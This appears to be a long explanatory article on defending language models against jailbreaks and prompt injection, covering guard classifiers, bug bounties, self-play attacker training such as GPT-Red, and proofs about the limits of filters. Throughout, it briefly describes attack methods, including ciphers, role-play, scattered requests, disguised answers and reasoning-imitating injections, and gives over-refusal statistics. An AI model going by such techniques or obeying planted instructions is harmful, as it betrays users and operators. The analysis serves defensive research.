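The researchers worked with six attack families and gave the defender one successful attack from each. For each family, Llama 3.1 70B summarised the example's strategy and wrote 1,000 new attacks that used the same strategy for different harmful purposes. The researchers left the main model unchanged and fine-tuned the guard classifier Llama Guard 2 to check incoming requests, using the generated attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from real users. They then set the classifier's threshold so that the system would refuse about as many ordinary requests as before.

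This was the best of the five methods they compared. Averaged over three main models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% on the new attacks and 3.2% on the altered versions.

The table describes the altered versions.

| Family | Attack the defender saw | Altered version |
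|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user tells the model to change its rules | Adds another instruction that discourages refusal |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | Contains more examples |
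| Crescendo | The conversation escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's messages as well |
| Cipher | The user encodes the request | Uses a different code |

Each altered version keeps the central method of its family, and the defender has already seen an example of that method. The classifier had also seen some of the alterations. The altered PAIR attacks differ from the originals by using translation, misspellings and stray characters, all of which the ReNeLLM attacks already used. Since the classifier was trained on all six families together, it could have learned about the method from one family and the alterations from another.

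Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but every attack family they tested was also in the training data. The 93.6% therefore measures how well a repair works within a family. They could have checked whether the repair extends to a new family by training the classifier on five families and testing it on the sixth.

With 1,000 generated variants per family, the attack success rate across both kinds of test was about 1.3%. It was 12% when the researchers instead repeated the one example from each family until the training set was the usual size. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement must have come from the variety of the examples.

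One likely reason is that a classifier trained on copies of a single attack can learn to recognise its subject or exact words. The variants change the harmful purpose but keep the strategy, so the strategy becomes the most useful thing to learn. Two simpler defences, one based on text patterns and the other on sentence embeddings, gained less from the variants, and the success rates of attacks against them only about halved.

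Using a more capable generator also helped, but less consistently. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though some larger generators did worse than smaller ones.

Some of the generated attacks were faulty. One was supposed to be an encoded request for help breaking into a network, but it decoded to a muddled question about secure access. Another was supposed to be a request for a bomb but was instead a question about how to make a device to warn people in an emergency. If such examples are labeled "attack", the classifier may learn to block harmless requests.

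The tests would probably not have revealed this problem. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues measured them on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that the classifier may have adapted to that collection. They also used a version without inappropriate content, which probably contained few of the borderline requests that a stricter classifier would block by mistake.

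### What if nobody notices the attack?

A rapid response can begin only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect harmful answers by checking them later, even if the check is too slow or expensive to run before users see them. In their experiments, a judge model did the checking.

This judge may have the same blind spots as the training data. For example, if it performs poorly in Hausa, it may miss a harmful answer in Hausa, and the developer will not generate variants of the attack that produced it. The repairs would then concentrate on forms of attack that the judge already handles well. Reports from users and outside researchers could help, since they don't depend on the judge.

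Even when detection works, the first few attacks have already succeeded. Peng and colleagues think this is acceptable when an attacker needs many conversations to cause serious harm, because the developer has time to respond. Responding after detection is a poor defence if a single answer could be catastrophic.

### Generating data before an attack succeeds

Anthropic used generated data on a much larger scale in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. It wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The researchers were mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an attacker would need help with many separate steps.

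The constitution behind the data lists both restricted and permitted subjects. In the chemical weapons version, the restricted subjects include producing certain chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry. The helpful-only model writes requests on all these subjects, with both harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers then augment this data, sometimes applying several changes to one example.

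Developers can also add automated red teaming, in which they give a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to write new attacks on the system. For a long conversation, the model first outlines the stages and then writes the messages. This can produce new wordings and combinations, but the model may not discover a new family of techniques because it works from ones people have already described.

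The researchers trained two classifiers on the data. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The researchers tested an improved version of the system by combining jailbreak techniques into thousands of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only the attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. They describe these attacks as held out, meaning that the techniques were not used to augment the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the attacks on its own and over 95% with the classifiers.

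The result is impressive, but there are several reasons to think it overstates how well the classifiers would handle new attacks:

- The held-out set contains 5,681 attacks, but Anthropic's announcement gives the same results for a set of 10,000. Some of the attacks behind the headline figure may therefore have used techniques from the training data.
- The techniques were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier sees only answers, which may have looked familiar. It actually did better on the held-out set. The researchers suggest that these attacks made Claude's answers worse and more suspicious-looking.
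- They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their test collection while keeping false alarms within set limits. This probably had only a small effect, since there were just two thresholds to choose.

The system that achieved this result used no data from automated red teaming. In early experiments, the supposedly harmless examples from that process were too similar to the restricted subjects, which made the training labels less reliable. The result is therefore due to the constitution-based data, its augmentation, and the classifier design.

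### Which parts of the data mattered?

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, training on more data made the classifiers substantially better at catching attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. Using more kinds of augmentation also generally helped, in an experiment with a quarter of the usual training data. The paper presents these results only as charts, which show the direction clearly but don't isolate the effect of any one kind of augmentation. Larger classifiers also did better.

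The harmless data had a surprisingly large effect. In one experiment, the researchers removed the examples generated from the permitted subjects but kept a fixed pool of other harmless conversations. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40% compared with leaving them out.

Training a classifier on harmless examples can help it catch more attacks. Suppose a classifier gives school chemistry questions almost the same score as questions about making weapons. To avoid blocking students, the developer has to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through. If training on harmless chemistry questions teaches the classifier to distinguish the two, the developer can lower the threshold without blocking as many students.

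The classifiers caused little over-refusal overall. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. But most people don't ask Claude about chemistry, and in a separate sample of chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions called GPQA, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

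Closing a gap causes the most over-refusal for people whose harmless requests resemble the attacks. An average over all users can hide this, just as an average failure rate can hide a weakness. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so over-refusal may decrease as the classifiers improve.

Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, and its instructions are to do so whatever the message contains. This rule may be sensible when the alternative is missing a request about nerve agents, but it would also block a user who wants to invent a secret code for a children's game.

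### Human attackers

Before building the improved version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a stricter prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons.

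None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, so the result is better evidence about very strict systems than about ones people would want to use. The most successful participants often reworded the questions to sound harmless, or got long answers that scored well with the automated grader. The researchers believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

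In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It reported that the 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations.

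The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. None of these was new, and Anthropic had trained its classifiers to block coded communication. Including a family of attacks in the training data had therefore made those attacks much harder to use but had not eliminated them.

The demonstration differed from real use in two ways that helped the attackers. They used an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have retrained them after the first successful attack. The demonstration therefore exposed gaps left by the original data without testing how quickly new data could have closed them.

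### What did the 2026 successor change?

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes two further weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through a longer harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the request.

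Generating more data cannot fix the second weakness. Suppose the user and the model agree to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The output classifier receives only the answer, which may look like a recipe. In another conversation, the same text could be a real recipe. More training data cannot help a classifier tell two identical texts apart, so the developer has to give it the request as well.

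Anthropic therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this, without special training. Next, they used a small classifier, which takes little compute, to screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, they replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads Claude's internal activations, and combined its score with the larger classifier's.

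The researchers tested each system in a bug bounty with eight questions about dangerous weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks per million attempts | User traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
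| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Switching to an exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks. The change in architecture is the most likely reason, since the classifier was the same. But the rates are based on very few attacks, with 13 found against the older system in 695,000 attempts and two against the exchange classifier in 226,000. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four attacks, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

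The later improvements are harder to explain because the researchers changed the architecture and also built the classifiers from newer models. All the systems used synthetic data made by much the same method as in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes no new data aimed at scattered requests or disguised answers, and no experiment that separates the effect of data from that of the other changes. The researchers trained the probe on only about a quarter of the data and found that more examples did not improve it.

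The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though their training data came from the same source. Together they caught more attacks than either did alone. A developer can therefore sometimes get more protection from the same data by also training a different kind of classifier on it.

Better methods reduced the refusal rate by about a third, from 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the older design to 0.05%, according to the table. The researchers compare the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a nearly eightfold improvement. The computation required fell far more than the refusal rate.

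The new design did not stop every attack either. Expert attackers outside the bug bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier followed by a larger one, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Bug bounty participants found one high-risk attack on the final system and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The attacks that get through may also be less useful. The researchers tested two that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find versions that lower accuracy less.

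### Does a repair cause other problems?

Adding attacks to the training data can make a system worse if the attacks are poor examples. When Anthropic trained its classifiers on every attack that its automated red teaming counted as a success, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests and became worse at catching real jailbreaks. Many of those attacks had not obtained an answer to the original question.

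The researchers responded by keeping only attacks that produced a relevant answer. They also added about as many harmless questions on the same dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless questions usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

Training on a new task can also cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at something it learned earlier. None of these three projects measured this thoroughly. After the past-tense repair, GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused at least 98% of direct harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not retest it on other jailbreaks or on ordinary tasks such as mathematics.

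Other experiments suggest that forgetting is a serious risk when a developer retrains the main model. For example, training on the multi-turn data in SafeMTData more than halved Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics. Training a separate guard classifier avoids this problem because the main model does not change, but the classifier could still forget an older family of attacks when it learns a new one.

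Peng and colleagues trained their classifier on all six families at once, so their results don't show what happens when repairs are made one at a time. To find out, a developer could repair one family, then a second, and test the first again. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends such repeated tests because a new version can look better overall yet have become especially vulnerable to one type of jailbreak. A developer can also keep the old examples and retrain on everything each time, which takes more compute but makes a new repair less likely to undo an earlier one.

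### How far does a repair extend?

Repairs have worked well within the same family of requests. The past-tense repair worked on new harmful requests, and the rapid response method stopped most altered attacks. There is much less evidence about whether a repair extends to a different kind of request. In early experiments, Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned a model on successful attacks and found that the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one of their reasons for using separate classifiers. They give no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear.

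The public demonstration suggests that even a known family of attacks can be too large to cover completely. Persistent attackers can keep trying new ciphers, role-plays and substitute words until they find a version that the classifier misses. Retraining after each successful attack probably makes the next one harder to find, but the developer still relies on a user, a paid tester or an attacker model trained by self-play to find it first.

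## Can automated search find every gap, or does the chase never end?

A developer can train a language model to look for attacks instead of waiting for people to find the next gap. In self-play, this attacker model and a defender model train against each other, so the search continues as the defender improves.

### How does self-play work?

A simple version works in rounds. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting help to forge a parking placard, and writes a request. The defender answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it is, the attacker gets a reward of 1 and the defender gets −1; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Reinforcement learning then makes each model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward, and the next round starts with the updated models.

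Suppose role-play requests succeed 60% of the time and translated requests 50%. The attacker gets the most reward by always using role-play, so training pushes it to do so. The defender then sees many role-plays and learns to refuse them. Once role-play succeeds only 10% of the time, translation brings more reward, and the attacker's training starts to favour it. The reward can therefore push the attacker towards new attacks without anyone listing them beforehand.

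But the attacker is rewarded only for success, so while role-play works best, each update makes role-play more common and other attacks rarer. By the time the defender has learned to refuse role-plays, the attacker may hardly ever try a translation, and it can't be rewarded for attacks it never tries. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes this problem in earlier automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. After a long period of translated requests, the defender may also become weak against role-play again, and the two models could keep repeating the same attacks and defences.

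The judge's blind spots limit the search too. If a request in Hausa gets a harmful answer but the judge misses the harm, the attacker gets no reward and learns to stop writing such requests, so the attack success rate during training won't show the gap.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. They started with 26,000 plain requests from the WildJailbreak data, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender then answers them. The model reasons before writing in both roles, but neither role sees the other's reasoning.

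A classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender loses reward for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains from either mistake. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original request, so it can't win a refusal by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

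The researchers compared this attacker with one trained against a defender that never changed. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied by a measure based on sentence embeddings. The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into the 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers had started with. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks when the defender was fixed, but no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

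So a defender that changes seems to keep the attacker from settling on one tactic. But 4.6 is still small, and sorting attacks into a fixed list can't reveal a tactic that isn't on it. The self-play attacks were also much less predictable to the original model, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of novelty, though awkward wording can have the same effect. Tava's finding that an attacker lost nearly 40% of its initial variety in self-play doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because an attacker can lose variety and still keep more of it than one trained against a fixed defender.

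The next table shows the defender's gains with Qwen2.5 14B. The middle column shows a version trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests. Both trained versions also received ordinary instruction data.

| Test | Original model | Fixed requests | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
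| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play beat training on fixed requests in three of the four attack tests. The gain was largest on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the plain requests for training. Self-play made no difference on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to act as if it had no rules, and it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

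The abstract's claimed improvement of "up to 95%" matches a result for Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak attacks, the same model's rate fell more in absolute terms, from 67.5% to 21.4%, but about one in five attacks still succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models against attackers not used in training. On the 14B model, training cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites single requests, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which works over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66% on the 14B model and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker sends one message and the defender answers it, so the attacker could not discover gradual escalation, and the trained models remained largely vulnerable to it.

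### Can self-play guarantee a safe model?

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

The proof gives each answer a reward, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. The reward is negative for a harmful answer and zero for a bare refusal. The defender could refuse everything, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt got an answer with a negative reward, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero. The attacker would then gain by changing its strategy, so the players couldn't have been at equilibrium. Therefore, at equilibrium, no prompt gets a harmful answer.

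The argument is sound, but it assumes an attacker that can switch to any prompt. A real attacker model only tries prompts that it has a reasonable chance of writing. If it never writes in isiZulu, training can appear to settle while harmful requests in isiZulu still succeed. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't cover harms that the reward model misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and the table shows how far their own models were from one.

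### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI published results from self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something a model reads. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a web page telling an AI agent to send them the user's private files. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get a forbidden answer.

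The researchers built their training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train agents, including browsing the web, reading email, calling software functions and writing code. In some environments, the attacker produced an image, such as an advertisement on a page that the agent saw as a screenshot. Others tested direct injection, where the attacker wrote a message that conflicted with higher-priority instructions. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks, both in single messages and over several turns.

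A typical round of injection training goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as one search result) and a malicious goal.
2. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original content at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks reject it, with zero reward, if it changes anything that a real outsider couldn't control.
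4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the malicious goal is achieved. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. The researchers reject attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This keeps the training realistic, but it could exclude some of the ciphers and odd formats that safety data tends to lack.

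In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including some that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. Varying the defenders addresses the problem more directly than asking the attacker for variety, because the attacker is then rewarded for finding new strategies.

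GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

The most useful evidence about self-play comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5-series defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and ended up most robust, as measured on direct injections kept out of training.

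### Is GPT-Red a better attacker than people?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Some of this advantage comes from being able to test drafts. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without special training, and did considerably better once it could try its attacks on the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so the training also helped. The competition test supplied the scenarios, and the researchers caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider.

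GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version found a class of injections that imitate the defender's chain of thought, so the defender treats the planted text as its own earlier reasoning. Other researchers found the same weakness at about the same time. Automated search can therefore find a family of attacks, not just new wordings, though in this case people would have found it anyway.

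### How robust did GPT-5.6 become?

OpenAI added attacks from GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6. The attacks that imitate reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that they succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model, so the paper's held-out tests are more informative. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's indirect attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area out of training, and excluded agentic coding entirely. On these tests, GPT-5.6 succeeded more than half of the time, and 89% of the time in the best case. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, since the researchers say that noise keeps any model from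 a perfect score on some tests. Even so, the protection extended to new attacks and tasks but was not complete.

Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red develop new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, where it could test and revise them. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, but it still uses only GPT-Red as the attacker.

As a check, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition. After a person corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that the model had resisted all of them. But those people had written their attacks for earlier models and couldn't revise them when GPT-5.6 refused, so the result shows only that old human attacks no longer work. A test with people attacking GPT-5.6 itself would have shown much more.

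All these figures come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also reflects every other change made between those models. Early versions of GPT-Red contributed to training from GPT-5.2 onward, according to the paper, or from GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. OpenAI says that the extra robustness did not reduce general abilities or cause unnecessary refusals, but the announcement gives no figures. However, the competition tests left out the safeguards around OpenAI's products, so attacks on the products should succeed less often.

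It is unclear how much of this applies to refusing harmful requests. It is often easy to check whether an injection succeeded, because the agent either sent the file or didn't. Whether an answer about chemistry is too detailed depends on the policy and on how a judge reads it, so the attacker gets a less reliable reward. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. The first two are where synthetic safety data has its best-documented gaps.

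### Attackers who change their methods

A model that resists the attacker its developer tested it against may still fail against a different one. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs attacks to beat it, whereas a fixed test reuses attacks written before the defence existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

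Self-play improves on a fixed test because its attacker adapts during training. But the attacker usually stops adapting when the developer releases the model, while outsiders can keep attacking it for as long as it is in use. They can also use methods that the attacker's environments didn't allow.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has some probability of an unwanted behaviour, however small, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't make the model safe against every prompt.

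A made-up example shows how prompt length can matter. Suppose a model's text behaves like a mixture from two sources, one safe and one harmful, and the harmful source starts with odds of one to a million. If each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come before harmful text as before safe text, twenty sentences multiply those odds by 2²⁰, about a million, and the two sources become about equally likely to supply the answer. Ten more sentences make the harmful source about a thousand times more likely than the safe one.

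Several defences remain possible despite this result. It doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely, though nobody knows how to confirm that for a large model. A developer could also limit the length of prompts, or block answers with a separate classifier. And a proof that a prompt exists doesn't mean that an attacker can find it easily.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers separate classifiers, which it calls filters. Its main result concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The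 proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle among them.

This is a more extreme form of the cipher problem, where a filter can't flag text it can't read. Further versions of the proof cover slower and more powerful filters, but they assume the attacker has a key matching one built into the model.

Filters that check a model's answers also have a limit. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there is another model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from ordinary ones. They acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters more for a subtly damaging business plan than for bomb instructions.

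From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety if they have no access to its internal workings. They admit that the model in their main proof is contrived. The proof shows that such models can exist, not that today's models are like this. It also doesn't rule out training the main model to refuse, or using classifiers that read its internal activations, such as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The main result doesn't apply to a prompt filter as powerful as the model, but then the developer has to make sure that the filter is safe as well.

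Together, the proofs rule out some guarantees, but they don't establish how many gaps an actual model has, how hard those gaps are to find, or whether they are becoming rarer.

### What do attack and defence cost?

A developer that can't close every gap could still try to make attacks too expensive. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the compute needed for attack and defence changes with scale. The researchers worked mostly with models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam, with up to about 12 billion parameters in one family and 14 billion in another. The attacks added a short string of text to make the model choose the wrong label. The defence was adversarial training, which meant repeatedly generating such attacks and training the model on them.

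They then asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate as the developer spends more on training. We can write this relationship as

A ∝ Dᵝ

where *D* is the computation spent on defence and *A* is the computation needed for the attack. If β is 1, both sides can double their spending and the success rate stays the same. If β is below 1, the attacker needs to increase spending by less than the developer does. With an illustrative β of 0.5, for instance, the developer would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs.

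In the spam task, β was below 1 at every model size. Across the models that Howe and colleagues studied, attack success rose when both sides doubled their computation. But larger models took more computation to attack, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The researchers raise the possibility that, if this trend continued, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Without adversarial training, however, larger models were not consistently more robust.

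β also compares only how fast the costs grow. A developer pays for training once, while an attacker who needs a new string for every request pays each time. An attacker with a jailbreak that works on many requests pays once and can share it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses data from this study to estimate how much defence is needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10%. Larger models reached that level with less computation relative to their pretraining. The absolute amount of computation can still rise with size, since Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computation for a given level of robustness.

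The researchers trained models against a weaker attack, which adds random text, but models of every size missed the 10% target when tested with a stronger attack. This is direct evidence that the quality of the attacker used in training matters, and that success against a weak attacker is little evidence that a model will resist a strong one. It is uncertain how far the results apply to jailbreaks, since adding strings of text to emails is very different from translation, role-play or a gradual conversation.

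### How many gaps are open at once?

A simple model helps to separate finding gaps from repairing them. The numbers here are illustrative. If attackers discover new families of attack at a steady rate, then on average

open gaps = new families per month × months to detect and repair each one

If two new attack families appear each month and each takes half a month to detect and repair, one gap is open on average. If each repair also protects against related attacks, so that half of future families never work, the rate falls to one a month and the average number of open gaps falls to 0.5.

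If new families arrive at random and the average number of open gaps is 0.5, the chance that no gap is open at a given moment is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, compared with 37% when the average is one. An attacker who can wait will still find an opening. With two new families a month, the developer would have to detect and repair each within about a day and a half to bring the average down to 0.1, which gives a 90% chance that no gap is open.

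Better generators can speed up repair, as in Rapid Response, but not the detection that comes before it. Suppose one family in twenty is never detected. With two new families a month, about 1.2 such gaps build up in a year, which is more than the average number open among the families the developer does detect. After a few years, the developer would be unaware of nearly all the open gaps.

The chase comes to an end only if the supply of new families runs out. Suppose there are *N* undiscovered families, and a month of searching with constant effort finds each with probability *q*. The expected number of new families found in month *t* is

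N q (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹

With 40 families and a 5% chance of finding each one in a given month, the search finds on average two new families in the first month, about 1.1 in the twelfth and 0.6 in the twenty-fourth. A falling number of new families at constant search effort therefore indicates that the search is converging.

But new abilities can add new families. Attackers have something new to try when a model learns to read another encoding or an agent gains access to email. If one new family appears each month, the number found each month levels off at one instead of approaching zero, because the supply of undiscovered families stops shrinking once discoveries match additions. Self-play would then have to continue for as long as models gain abilities.

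This test works only if the search effort stays constant. A developer that doubles its search each year may keep finding as many new families as before, even if they are getting harder to find. OpenAI increased its computation with each generation of attackers, and it reports attack success rates instead of counts of new families. Its figures show that GPT-5.6 is more robust than earlier models, but not whether new kinds of attack are running out.

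The number of new families found can also fall because the attacker has settled on a few tactics, even though many gaps remain. A developer could check for this by building two attackers separately. Suppose one finds 20 families and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first attacker found two thirds of the second's families, so if the searches were independent, its 20 families are about two thirds of the total. The total is then about 30, and since the two attackers found 25 between them, about five are still unknown. If both attackers learned from the same judge, though, they will tend to miss the same attacks, and the true number will be higher.
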